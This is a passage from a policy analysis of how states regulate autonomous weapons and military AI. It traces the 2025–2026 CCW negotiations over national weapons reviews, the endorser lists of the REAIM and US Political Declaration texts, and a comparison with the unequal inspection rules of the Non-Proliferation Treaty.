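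Most states known to review their weapons still want further rules, which is evidence against the idea that reviews can replace a treaty. In November 2025, 42 parties declared in a working paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. They included eight of the thirteen states known to conduct reviews: Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Some of these eight have decades of experience with reviews. Switzerland, which had promoted reviews jointly with the Netherlands, said in September 2026 that it sought a legally binding instrument and could accept one that also had non-binding parts.

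### What happened to the review clause

The group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists steps for states to take before deployment and, where applicable, throughout a weapon's life. Under it, states "should" conduct legal reviews, and they should also review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The text encourages the voluntary exchange of practice, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information".

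Some participants at consultations early in 2026 complained that the text recommended reviews, testing and training when it should require them, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Their complaint was fair for the states that Article 36 binds. The clause used the word "must" by the final session, which opened on 31 August.

| | December 2025 draft | Draft debated in the final session | Outcome on 4 September 2026 |
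|---|---|---|---|
| Force of the clause | States "should" review, in addition to their legal obligations | States "must" review, in accordance with their legal obligations | "Must", which Turkey reads as each state's own obligations |
| Modified systems | States should review changes with a "significant" impact | States must review changes with a "substantial" impact | Negotiators dropped the clause |

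The September version used a stronger verb but had a narrower reach, since it only required states to do what their obligations already demanded. The December version called for every state to review autonomous weapons "in addition to" its legal obligations, so it also covered states with no treaty duty to review. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey, which is outside Additional Protocol I, said a few hours before adoption that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that it did not accept that the text reflected customary law. On that reading, the clause requires nothing new of Turkey, India, Israel, Pakistan or the United States, none of which is party to the Protocol. The report is not binding, so neither verb creates a legal duty, but the wording matters because negotiators will start from it next time.

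Ukraine took a different view of the same clause, arguing that reviews have little to do with membership of the Protocol, since some non-members have effective procedures and some members have none. It saw a duty to review as an emerging standard that the text could strengthen. The record of which states conduct reviews supports Ukraine's claim about members and non-members, but Turkey's statement will make it harder to cite the text as evidence of customary law.

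Losing the clause on modified weapons may do more practical damage, because software changes so often. Under the December text, the hypothetical drone in the previous section would probably have needed a new review after engineers retrained it overnight. Delegations had argued over how large a change should trigger a review. Mexico and Belgium disliked the word "substantial". Britain preferred "material", which it called more familiar to people who carry out reviews, and Mozambique also leaned towards it. Several delegations wanted to delete the paragraph, while Spain, Panama and Ukraine defended it as a safeguard. France and Ireland noted its absence the following week. The United States said the group had not had time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems.

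Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators also removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes these cuts to pressure from "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Several of the removed terms describe qualities a reviewer would test. Britain told the session that traceability means being able to reconstruct how an AI system reached an output and what data went into it. Without such a record, even the state that owns the weapon would struggle to find out why it hit a school bus, for example.

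None of the drafts gave an outside body any role. The December version requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, and few delegations questioned the word "internal". Peru said it could accept "effective mechanisms" without "internal". Ukraine argued that the duty to suppress violations did not lie exclusively within a state's own jurisdiction. Mozambique, by contrast, wanted each state to determine its own mechanisms. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which attended as observers, proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to review how a weapon had functioned, but their wording left the logs with the state that owned the weapon.

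On the afternoon of the group's last day, the chair suspended the formal meeting with a recommendation to "stop the clock". Delegates adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, although its official date is the 4th.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew from 42 parties to the convention in November 2025 to more than 70 states, including 66 parties, by August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Much of the rise came when African states joined at the March session, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). In September the total reached 76 states, including 70 parties, or 55 percent of the convention's membership. Algeria spoke for the African parties, and Brazil delivered a statement for 47 states.

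Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Review Conference, uses a looser criterion. According to the legal news site Jurist, it counts states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The count also appears to include states outside the CCW, as the earlier totals did, so it would be wrong to read it as 98 of the 128 parties.

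The conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the committee responsible for the issue, had already circulated a compromise. It provided for fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The seven countries had wanted twenty-five days and a draft within a single year.

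Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate, but by Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the drafts through the last night. He favours a treaty and sometimes relies on unnamed delegates, but he gives the changes in order. On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol". This became a "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

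The experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide its legal force at the end. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered the technology. As in 2023, the parties have left the nature of the instrument open, but they now have an agreed text to work from.

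### Does the split follow possession of the technology?

If self-review mainly serves the states that hold autonomous weapons, those states are likely to defend it and the others to oppose it. Several governments fit that pattern, but several do not.

| State | Autonomous weapons technology | Does Article 36 bind it? | A new treaty | National reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Little | Yes | Wants negotiations on a protocol | Warns against a patchwork of national approaches |
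| New Zealand | Little | Yes | Wants a binding instrument | Conducts them |
| Pakistan | Some armed drones | No | Wants a protocol | Useful but not sufficient |
| Ukraine | Wartime developer and user | Yes | Endorsed most of the draft elements | Wants a firm duty to conduct them |
| China | Major developer | Yes | Wants a mandate acceptable to all | Did not raise them in September 2026 |
| India | Developer | No | Wants more deliberation | Wants to exchange practice on applying the agreed rules |
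| Turkey | Developer and exporter of drones | No | Opposes a binding instrument | Only within each state's own obligations |
| Israel | Developer and exporter | No | Voted against the 2026 resolution on negotiations | Conducts them, without calling them obligatory |

Opposition to a treaty comes mostly from states with the technology. In 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, named Britain, the United States, India and Russia as the states that had used the consensus rule to stop progress towards regulation, and noted that all four were already developing autonomous weapons. But having the technology doesn't predict opposition very well. France and Germany have large arms industries and back negotiations, while Britain held back (Article 36, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*). Ukraine, which has more battlefield experience with drones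 than almost anyone, wanted stricter wording than many states at peace.

China's position is unclear. It welcomed the September report, said it supported developing rules within the convention, and asked for a mandate that everybody could accept. It was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October. A government risks little by taking this position when others are certain to use their veto.

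Alliances explain some of the variation. In 2025 the United States submitted a working paper with ten allies: Australia, Britain, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and South Korea. Later that year, none of the ten joined the 42 parties that offered to negotiate. Latvia and Estonia have no lead in autonomous weapons to protect, so closeness to Washington or fear of Russia seems a better explanation for their caution. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had also formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft text.

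American allies did not vote as a block, though, and some asked for rules that the United States opposed. Seventeen of the 42 parties belong to NATO, including Norway and Finland, which border Russia. Of the eleven European states that wrote a separate working paper in 2025, all but the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks, joined the 42.

Rivalry probably explains part of Pakistan's position. India develops autonomous weapons, and Pakistan's 2023 paper dwells on the dangers that a weaker neighbour would fear: a lower threshold for war, pre-emptive strikes and targeted killings on another state's territory. It warned that if states failed to agree on rules, they would have to defend themselves "with the capabilities at their disposal". Pakistan might want verification because it dislikes self-review on principle, or because it expects India to gain more from weapons that nobody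 inspects. The paper is consistent with either motive, and it would take an offer of inspections on Pakistani soil to tell them apart.

### Did the objectors leave?

States have complained, but none of the governments that spoke at the September preparatory meeting proposed leaving the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the CCW's strength was that it brought together states with different capabilities. Cuba called for renewed trust in the convention. Brazil thought the CCW offered the best path but added that the goal could not be postponed indefinitely. Panama went furthest, saying that if the parties only renewed the old kind of mandate, they should cut the annual meetings from ten days to five at most. It also wanted to explore Article 8, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol.

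States have also used the UN General Assembly, largely to press the CCW into action. A resolution of December 2024 set up informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members, including those that never joined the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that 96 states took part in May 2025. It also counted 156 states in support of a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for another in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained.

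The 2026 resolution sent the matter back to Geneva by calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". It left open whether the instrument would be binding, so even governments that preferred guidelines could vote for it. This helps to explain why it attracted so many more states than the 98 recorded at the Review Conference three weeks later.

Critics who urge states to take the talks elsewhere mainly object to the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty. It named four faults, none of which concerned who checks the weapons: no common purpose among the parties, decisions by consensus, no deadlines and threats to inclusivity. After the November conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, blamed consensus for "an empty agreement". Løvold concluded that states serious about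 protecting people would now have to look elsewhere. Belgium had warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

The need for consensus would be an obstacle whatever the treaty contained. If each of the 128 parties had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28 percent of the time (0.99^128 ≈ 0.28). In reality the objectors are few and known in advance. The United States and Russia could have vetoed an inspectorate as easily as they resisted the word "negotiate", and the majority would have been just as frustrated.

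The majority's documents also suggest that the parties were not divided over self-review. The 42 states that offered to negotiate in 2025 called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it left reviews, investigations and the choice of control measures to each state. Pakistan, one of the 42, may have hoped to add verification later, since their paper said that negotiators could settle outstanding issues once talks began. But it didn't make an outside check a condition for starting.

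Self-review and the consensus rule still reinforce each other. A state that can veto a treaty can keep its own reviews as the only check on its weapons and discuss alternatives for as long as it likes. If the majority used Article 8 or the General Assembly to write a treaty without the United States and Russia, the treaty would bind neither of them, and outsiders would still have to take their reviews on trust.

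## Who joined the voluntary declarations on military AI?

During the Geneva talks, governments also wrote voluntary texts on military AI that leave each endorser to implement them and judge its own conduct. They are a more direct test than a treaty of whether self-review alienates other states, because a government can join without ratifying anything. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague. Later REAIM summits met in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and each summit produced its own text.

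### What endorsers agree to

The Political Declaration's ten measures apply to everything from payroll software to weapons. Under one of them, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI lawful. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that reviews are only an example, and that training or a system for reporting violations could also count. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. On their reading, a government can endorse it without ever reviewing a weapon.

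Under another measure, a state's methods, data and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks add that nobody outside the state's own defence establishment needs to be able to audit them, which makes this self-review by design. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and each state decides what is appropriate.

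Follow-up began in March 2024, when the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The delegates planned working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, and the oversight group took up legal reviews. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn were describing the declaration's training and support for other countries in the past tense, and they suggested that REAIM take over some of it (*Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*).

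The REAIM texts have grown more specific. The Call to Action issued in The Hague (REAIM, 2023) invites states to develop national frameworks and exchange good practice, but does not mention legal reviews. The Seoul Blueprint for Action lists 20 actions on matters such as human responsibility and the ability to explain and trace what AI systems produce. Pathways to Action, the A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026), invites states to keep audit trails and to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, in line with their existing obligations. States may also share their review methods "where consistent with national security" and, on the same condition, explore visits to one another's facilities. These visits are the closest any of the texts comes to an outside check, though the host would decide what visitors saw.

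REAIM has little in place for following up on its summits. An expert commission that grew out of the first summit recommended a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. The A Coruña text includes neither, and that summit ended without a plan for a fourth, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

### Who is on the lists

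Governments have published the names of endorsers for three of the four texts. Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists those for the Call to Action, and the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists those for the American text as of November 2023. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 endorsers by July 2026. South Korea announced only the total number of endorsers for the Seoul text.

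| Endorsers | The Hague, February 2023 | Political Declaration, November 2023 | A Coruña, by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 57 | 46 | 45 |
| Europe, Turkey and the Caucasus | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| East Asia, Southeast Asia and Oceania | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Africa | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Latin America | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Middle East | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| South Asia | 0 | 0 | 1 |
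| *United States and its allies* | 32 | 33 | 28 |
| *Developers or users of autonomous weapons, out of eight* | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The last two rows each include states from several regions. "Allies" means the present members of NATO plus Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, but not the Latin American states in the Rio Treaty. No official register shows which armies field autonomous weapons, so the last row uses eight governments known to develop or use them: Britain, China, India, Israel, Russia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States. Of these eight, Britain and Turkey are on all three lists, while India, Israel and Russia are on none.

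European states made up between 61 and 78 percent of the endorsers of each declaration. The Political Declaration drew most heavily on American allies, and only Norway and Poland were missing among today's NATO members. Its support later broadened slightly. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists the Dominican Republic among the signatories, and Bahrain helped to chair the working groups. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, put the total at 58 by the end of 2024.

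Four African states joined each declaration, but only Morocco joined all three. Liberia, Libya and Malawi joined the Political Declaration; Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe joined the Call to Action; and Ghana, Kenya and Senegal joined the A Coruña text. Ten African governments have therefore accepted at least one self-implemented text, and they would probably not have signed any if they objected to the design. The turnover seems to have more to do with which governments attended each meeting and had time to clear the text at home.

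### The drop in 2026

The share of attending governments that signed on the spot fell from summit to summit. In The Hague, 57 nations signed and 20 others attending had not, according to Courthouse News, so about 74 percent signed. In Seoul, 61 signed, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Reuters counted 96 nations with government representatives there (Lee, in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*), so the share was about 64 percent. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 signed, or 41 percent.

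Ten more governments had joined the A Coruña text by July, so some of the shortfall in February was due to delay, and early press reports overstate the drop. The Political Declaration also grew slowly after its relaunch, from 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 to 54 by the following March.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts. China had endorsed only the first, although some news outlets wrongly reported that it endorsed neither. Twenty-four governments on the 2023 list are missing from the 2026 list, including all six from the Middle East and seven smaller or eastern NATO members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. Twelve others are on the 2026 list but not the 2023 list, among them Austria, Ireland, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine.

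Horowitz and Kahn blame the drop on alliance politics. They argue that governments unsure of where they stand with Washington find it hard to sign statements of principle that a great power might oppose. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that delegates in A Coruña also cited strained transatlantic relations. The absence of Poland and the Baltic states fits this explanation, since they rely heavily on American protection against Russia. But the absence of the United States did not stop most of its NATO allies, 24 of which signed.

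Self-review is a poor explanation for the fall from 61 signatures to 35, because all three summit texts left implementation to the endorsers. The level of detail did change. According to a Reuters report carried by bbc.bm (2026), some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies, which suggests that the text was too demanding for them rather than too weak.

### Reasons governments have given

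Few governments explain why they have not signed a voluntary text. The clearest objection to the Political Declaration concerned nuclear weapons. Its first version had a provision on AI in nuclear command and control, which some states saw as legitimising nuclear weapons, Palayer and Bruun report. The United States removed the provision before relaunching the declaration in November 2023. This met the states' objection without changing how compliance was checked.

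Other objections were about the forum. At the first summit, China recommended working through the United Nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI includes the view that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the field and undermine more inclusive efforts. Russia voted against a UN resolution that grew out of REAIM, saying it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group. The organisers of the Seoul summit had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

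African, Latin American and South Asian governments have said even less. The main accounts of the summits do not record any of them publicly refusing one of these texts because endorsers check themselves. But at a conference in Sierra Leone in April 2024, members of the West African bloc ECOWAS called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Liberia had already endorsed the Political Declaration by then, and fellow members Ghana and Senegal later endorsed the A Coruña text. The three evidently saw no contradiction between a treaty on autonomous weapons and a voluntary text on military AI in general.

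### Treaty supporters who signed anyway

Many other governments have done the same. Of the 42 parties that offered in 2025 to negotiate on autonomous weapons within the CCW, 22 endorsed the A Coruña text, making up almost half of its endorsers. Austria, which has led the campaign for a treaty, endorsed the Political Declaration and helped chair its working groups.

The most telling case is Pakistan, one of the sharpest critics of self-review in the Geneva treaty talks. It still endorsed the A Coruña text, which invites states to conduct their own legal reviews and share their methods only when national security allows. Pakistan may have judged that endorsing a non-binding text on a wider subject conceded nothing in the treaty talks.

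Among these 42 parties, 18 of the 20 European states endorsed the A Coruña text, but only three of the 12 Latin American states (Chile, Ecuador and Panama) and none of the five African states did. All 42 had taken the same position on negotiations, so a wish for a treaty can't explain the regional gap.

Distrust might explain the absences, because European governments are closer to the leading military powers and can better judge their assurances. A lack of staff might also explain them, especially for Lesotho or Sierra Leone. Brazil's absence looks more like a choice, because it delivered the joint statement of the 42 in Geneva.

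### The General Assembly vote

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also took its ideas to the UN General Assembly. Their 2024 resolution on military AI kept the spirit of the Seoul Blueprint, according to Palayer and Bruun, but dropped the reference to weapons of mass destruction. It invited states to share good practices and asked the secretary-general to collect their views. The resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and five states abstaining, whereas only 63 governments had endorsed the Blueprint.

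A second resolution, in December 2025, passed by 167 to 5 with five abstentions. The United States voted against it this time, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The resolution convened three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to every UN member. In October 2026 the UN announced another initiative on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

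Neither resolution set up an outside check, so self-review by itself did not stop the great majority of states from supporting them. But the comparison with REAIM is rough. Voting for a resolution takes little effort for a diplomat already in the room. These resolutions also mainly asked the secretary-general and the UN to act, while the REAIM texts ask the endorsers themselves to act. Support may also have risen because the forum was open to everyone, as critics of outside initiatives wanted.

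The list of co-sponsors is better evidence, because sponsoring a resolution is a deliberate act. Bolivia, Brazil and Nigeria all co-sponsored the 2025 resolution but did not endorse the A Coruña text two months later. Their willingness to back REAIM's ideas at the UN suggests that the obstacle was the forum or A Coruña's more detailed commitments. Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states also co-sponsored the resolution without endorsing the A Coruña text. Simple obedience to Washington cannot explain these five countries' decision, since the United States voted against the resolution they sponsored.

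### Distrust or small ministries?

It is hard to tell from signatures alone whether a state stayed out because its foreign ministry is small or because it distrusts the technology leaders, but written submissions help a little. When the secretary-general asked for views on military AI, only 31 states replied, compared with 73 for the same exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more capacity, or at least more developed positions, on autonomous weapons. A government that distrusted the leaders' assurances could have said so in its reply with little effort. At least 128 of the 159 states that had voted for the exercise sent nothing, which suggests that military AI in general was not yet a priority for them.

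Distrust therefore remains a possible reason for some absences, chiefly in Latin America and Africa, but there is little direct evidence for it. The lists show that many states without the technology accept self-implemented texts, and that their support rises when the whole UN membership takes part. Because every text left the checking to the endorsers, the lists cannot show whether more states would have joined one with stronger checks.

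A future REAIM host could test whether self-review keeps governments away by turning the A Coruña clause on visits into an optional commitment, under which endorsers would open a test centre to one another on the same terms. If governments that have stayed away from REAIM signed up, that would be the first direct sign that self-review had kept them out. If only the usual European endorsers signed up, the others would more likely be absent because they lack staff or interest.

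## Did unequal nuclear rules keep states out?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is openly unequal, unlike the voluntary texts on military AI, whose commitments are the same for every endorser. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and choose which of their plants inspectors may visit, while every other member must forgo them and open its whole civilian nuclear industry to inspection. If unequal checks drive states away, the effect should be easier to find here than almost anywhere else.

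### Two classes of member

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other state that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, promising in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepting safeguards under Article III. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on members that can share it to do so, and Article VI obliges all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. Diplomats and scholars often call this exchange a "grand bargain".

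Scholars disagree about how real the bargain was. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, cites Swango, who found no sign in diplomatic documents that negotiators saw nuclear help as given in return for staying non-nuclear. He also cites Fuhrmann, who found that, on average, membership did not make a state more likely to receive peaceful nuclear technology.

Safeguards work like an audit. A non-nuclear-weapon state reports all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency and explains how each plant operates. Inspectors count and weigh material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras, then compare what they find with the state's accounts. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If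 the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

The treaty requires no such audit of the five. Each has instead signed a voluntary-offer agreement with the agency.

| | Non-nuclear-weapon states | The five nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Why they accept inspectors | Article III requires it | They choose to |
| What inspectors may see | All material in peaceful use | Plants that the state puts on a list |
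| Where inspectors go | All the state's significant civilian plants | A few plants that the agency picks from the list |
| Can the state withdraw a plant? | Not while it remains in peaceful use | Yes |
| Would making a bomb break the treaty? | Yes | No |

Under a voluntary offer, outside inspectors verify only what the holder chooses to show them. They don't inspect its weapons, so to an outsider the offer is not much better than self-review. The offers exist because states complained. While negotiators were still drafting the treaty, West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets while American and British competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson responded by opening American nuclear plants to the agency, except those with direct national security significance. The objection to unequal inspection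 was therefore real, but the leaders could ease it with a small concession.

Nobody inspects progress on disarmament under Article VI. The five nuclear-weapon states judge their own record and report on it to the other parties, which makes Article VI the treaty's clearest case of self-review.

### Almost everyone joined, though some took decades

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That wide membership is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that unequal rules alienate other states. India, Israel and Pakistan have never signed, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined. These few absences still matter because about a fifth of the world's people live in India and Pakistan.

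Members also chose to keep the treaty. Its initial term was 25 years, and in 1995 the parties could have extended it for a fixed period and used the next deadline to press the five nuclear-weapon states on disarmament. They extended it permanently instead, without a vote, as part of a package that included principles on disarmament and a resolution on the Middle East.

But some of the states in that total waited decades to join. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, lists Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Cuba, Algeria and South Africa among them. Argentina and Brazil had long called the treaty discriminatory, and it was still as unequal when Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. By then, however, civilians had replaced their military rulers, and the two neighbours had ended their nuclear rivalry and begun to inspect each other.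 Their objection to discrimination was probably sincere, but it didn't keep them out once other reasons for staying out had gone.

### Pressure from suppliers

Some states joined the NPT because others pressured them, though the United States at first declined to do so. In 1969 President Richard Nixon said there was to be "no arm twisting" over the treaty, and his adviser Henry Kissinger later secretly told Japan that Washington would rather it did not ratify, so that China would stay unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions.

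India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, changed this policy. Five days later Kissinger ordered a review, and American officials soon named Italy and Japan as the holdouts to persuade. Canada, which exported uranium and reactors, reacted more sharply. O'Mahoney uses diplomatic records to trace what happened next. Canada told Italy that its uranium supply depended on ratification, and told South Korea the same about its reactor purchase. The United States led Japan to worry about its nuclear fuel and withdrew Kissinger's earlier advice. South Korea and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

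Many scholars, including Verdier, credit the United States with South Korea's decision to ratify, while O'Mahoney argues that Canada deserves the credit. Either way, the pressure came from threats to withhold peaceful technology as much as from promises to share it. O'Mahoney doesn't treat pressure as the only cause, noting that Japan was also negotiating with the inspection agency over how safeguards would apply to it. But these three ratifications are poor evidence that the governments found the treaty fair. In Italy and Japan, India's test had strengthened officials who wanted to keep a weapons option open.

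### What the statistics say about joining

Verdier provides the most detailed numbers. His explanation starts with pairs of rival neighbours, each deciding whether to give up the bomb. Let z measure how much a state fears or covets an advantage over its rival, c the cost of building a bomb, a the reward for joining the treaty and d the punishment for staying out. The state joins if

a + d ≥ z − c

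Once inside, it keeps its promise if

(1 − q)(a + s) ≥ z − c

where q is the chance that cheating goes unnoticed and s the punishment for a state that inspectors catch. Suppose that z − c is 6 and d is 2. The reward must then be at least 4. If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the punishment must be at least 8 to keep the state honest. If they miss only a fifth, 3.5 is enough. Good inspection makes it cheaper to keep members in line.

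Neither condition depends on whether the five admit inspectors themselves. A government that resents the inequality would need a larger reward for joining, but a state with no serious rival has so little to lose that only very strong resentment would keep it out. States with fierce rivals stay out even if they think the treaty is fair. States between these extremes need something extra, such as a promise of military protection.

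To test this account, Verdier followed 142 to 157 countries, depending on the version of the analysis, and estimated how various conditions changed the rate at which states that had not yet ratified did so. The study excludes the five nuclear-weapon states.

| Condition | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| A superpower has promised to defend the state | 71% higher |
| The state has an enduring rival | 41% lower |
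| The state belongs to the Rio Treaty, the defence pact of the Americas | 57% lower |
| Income per person is one standard deviation above average | 35% lower |
| Population is one standard deviation above average | 23% lower |
| The year falls between 1991 and 2002 | 131% higher |

For example, if an ordinary state had a 10 percent chance of ratifying each year, it would have about a 65 percent chance of ratifying within ten years. A similar state with an enduring rival would have a 5.9 percent chance each year and a 46 percent chance over ten years. One with a superpower's protection and no rival would have about an 85 percent chance over ten years. In Verdier's estimates the two effects are almost exactly equal in size, so a superpower's protection roughly cancels out a rivalry.

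An earlier working paper by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, *Leaders and Laggards* (2004), also treated ratification as a matter of security and economics. According to O'Mahoney, they considered how a dangerous neighbourhood interacts with a defence pact, and how advanced industry interacts with a need for energy.

Such studies can't show whether an equal treaty would have done better at attracting members. All non-nuclear states faced the same unequal text, so its inequality can't explain why some joined sooner than others. States might have differed in how sensitive they were to discrimination, but Verdier doesn't measure this.

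The closest thing to a sign of grievance in Verdier's data is that Latin American countries tended to ratify the NPT slowly, even though they had an American defence pact and, mostly, few dangerous enemies. Verdier has no ready explanation beyond their "love-hate relation" with the United States. Their own regional treaty against nuclear weapons, signed in 1967, may also have made the NPT less urgent. However, Verdier counts Mexico, Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia among the quick ratifiers.

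Verdier also reports that states ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. He attributes the slowdown to weak inspections and a breakdown in cooperation among nuclear exporters, and the recovery to the repair of both. If he is right, stronger verification attracts members. But the timing fits only loosely, since South Africa joined in 1991 and Argentina and Chile in 1995, before the agency adopted its main reform of inspections in 1997. The Cold War also ended in those years, and a variable that only marks a period can't separate these causes.

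Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu asked in 2016 whether NPT membership restrains states. States that never wanted nuclear weapons would readily ratify the treaty, so simply comparing members with non-members overstates its effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu adjusted for states' general willingness to commit to treaties and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Other results vary, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which reviews thirteen quantitative studies, questions whether statistics can settle the matter. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu think the treaty works partly because its inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing. If they are right, the NPT is not one of the undemanding agreements that Downs and colleagues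 warn about, and states joined it even though it required a lot of them.

### Why India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out

India has made the charge of discrimination most forcefully. A few months after its second round of nuclear tests, in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made five states' arsenals legitimate and that its permanent extension had made this inequality permanent. He also asked why nuclear deterrence should be wrong for India if it kept the peace for the West.

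In the same essay, Singh also argued from security, pointing to a nuclear-armed China on India's border and to the spread of nuclear technology in the region. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. Both arguments lead to the same policy, so it is hard to tell from the essay alone whether principle or fear mattered more.

India at times proposed an equal alternative. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi offered the United Nations a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2010 under international verification. This meets the test for genuine alienation better than Pakistan's position on autonomous weapons does, because India said it would accept outside inspection if everyone did. But India risked little by making the offer, since the five recognized nuclear powers were sure to refuse. Verdier argues that the superpowers were unwilling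 to disarm in exchange for India's membership.

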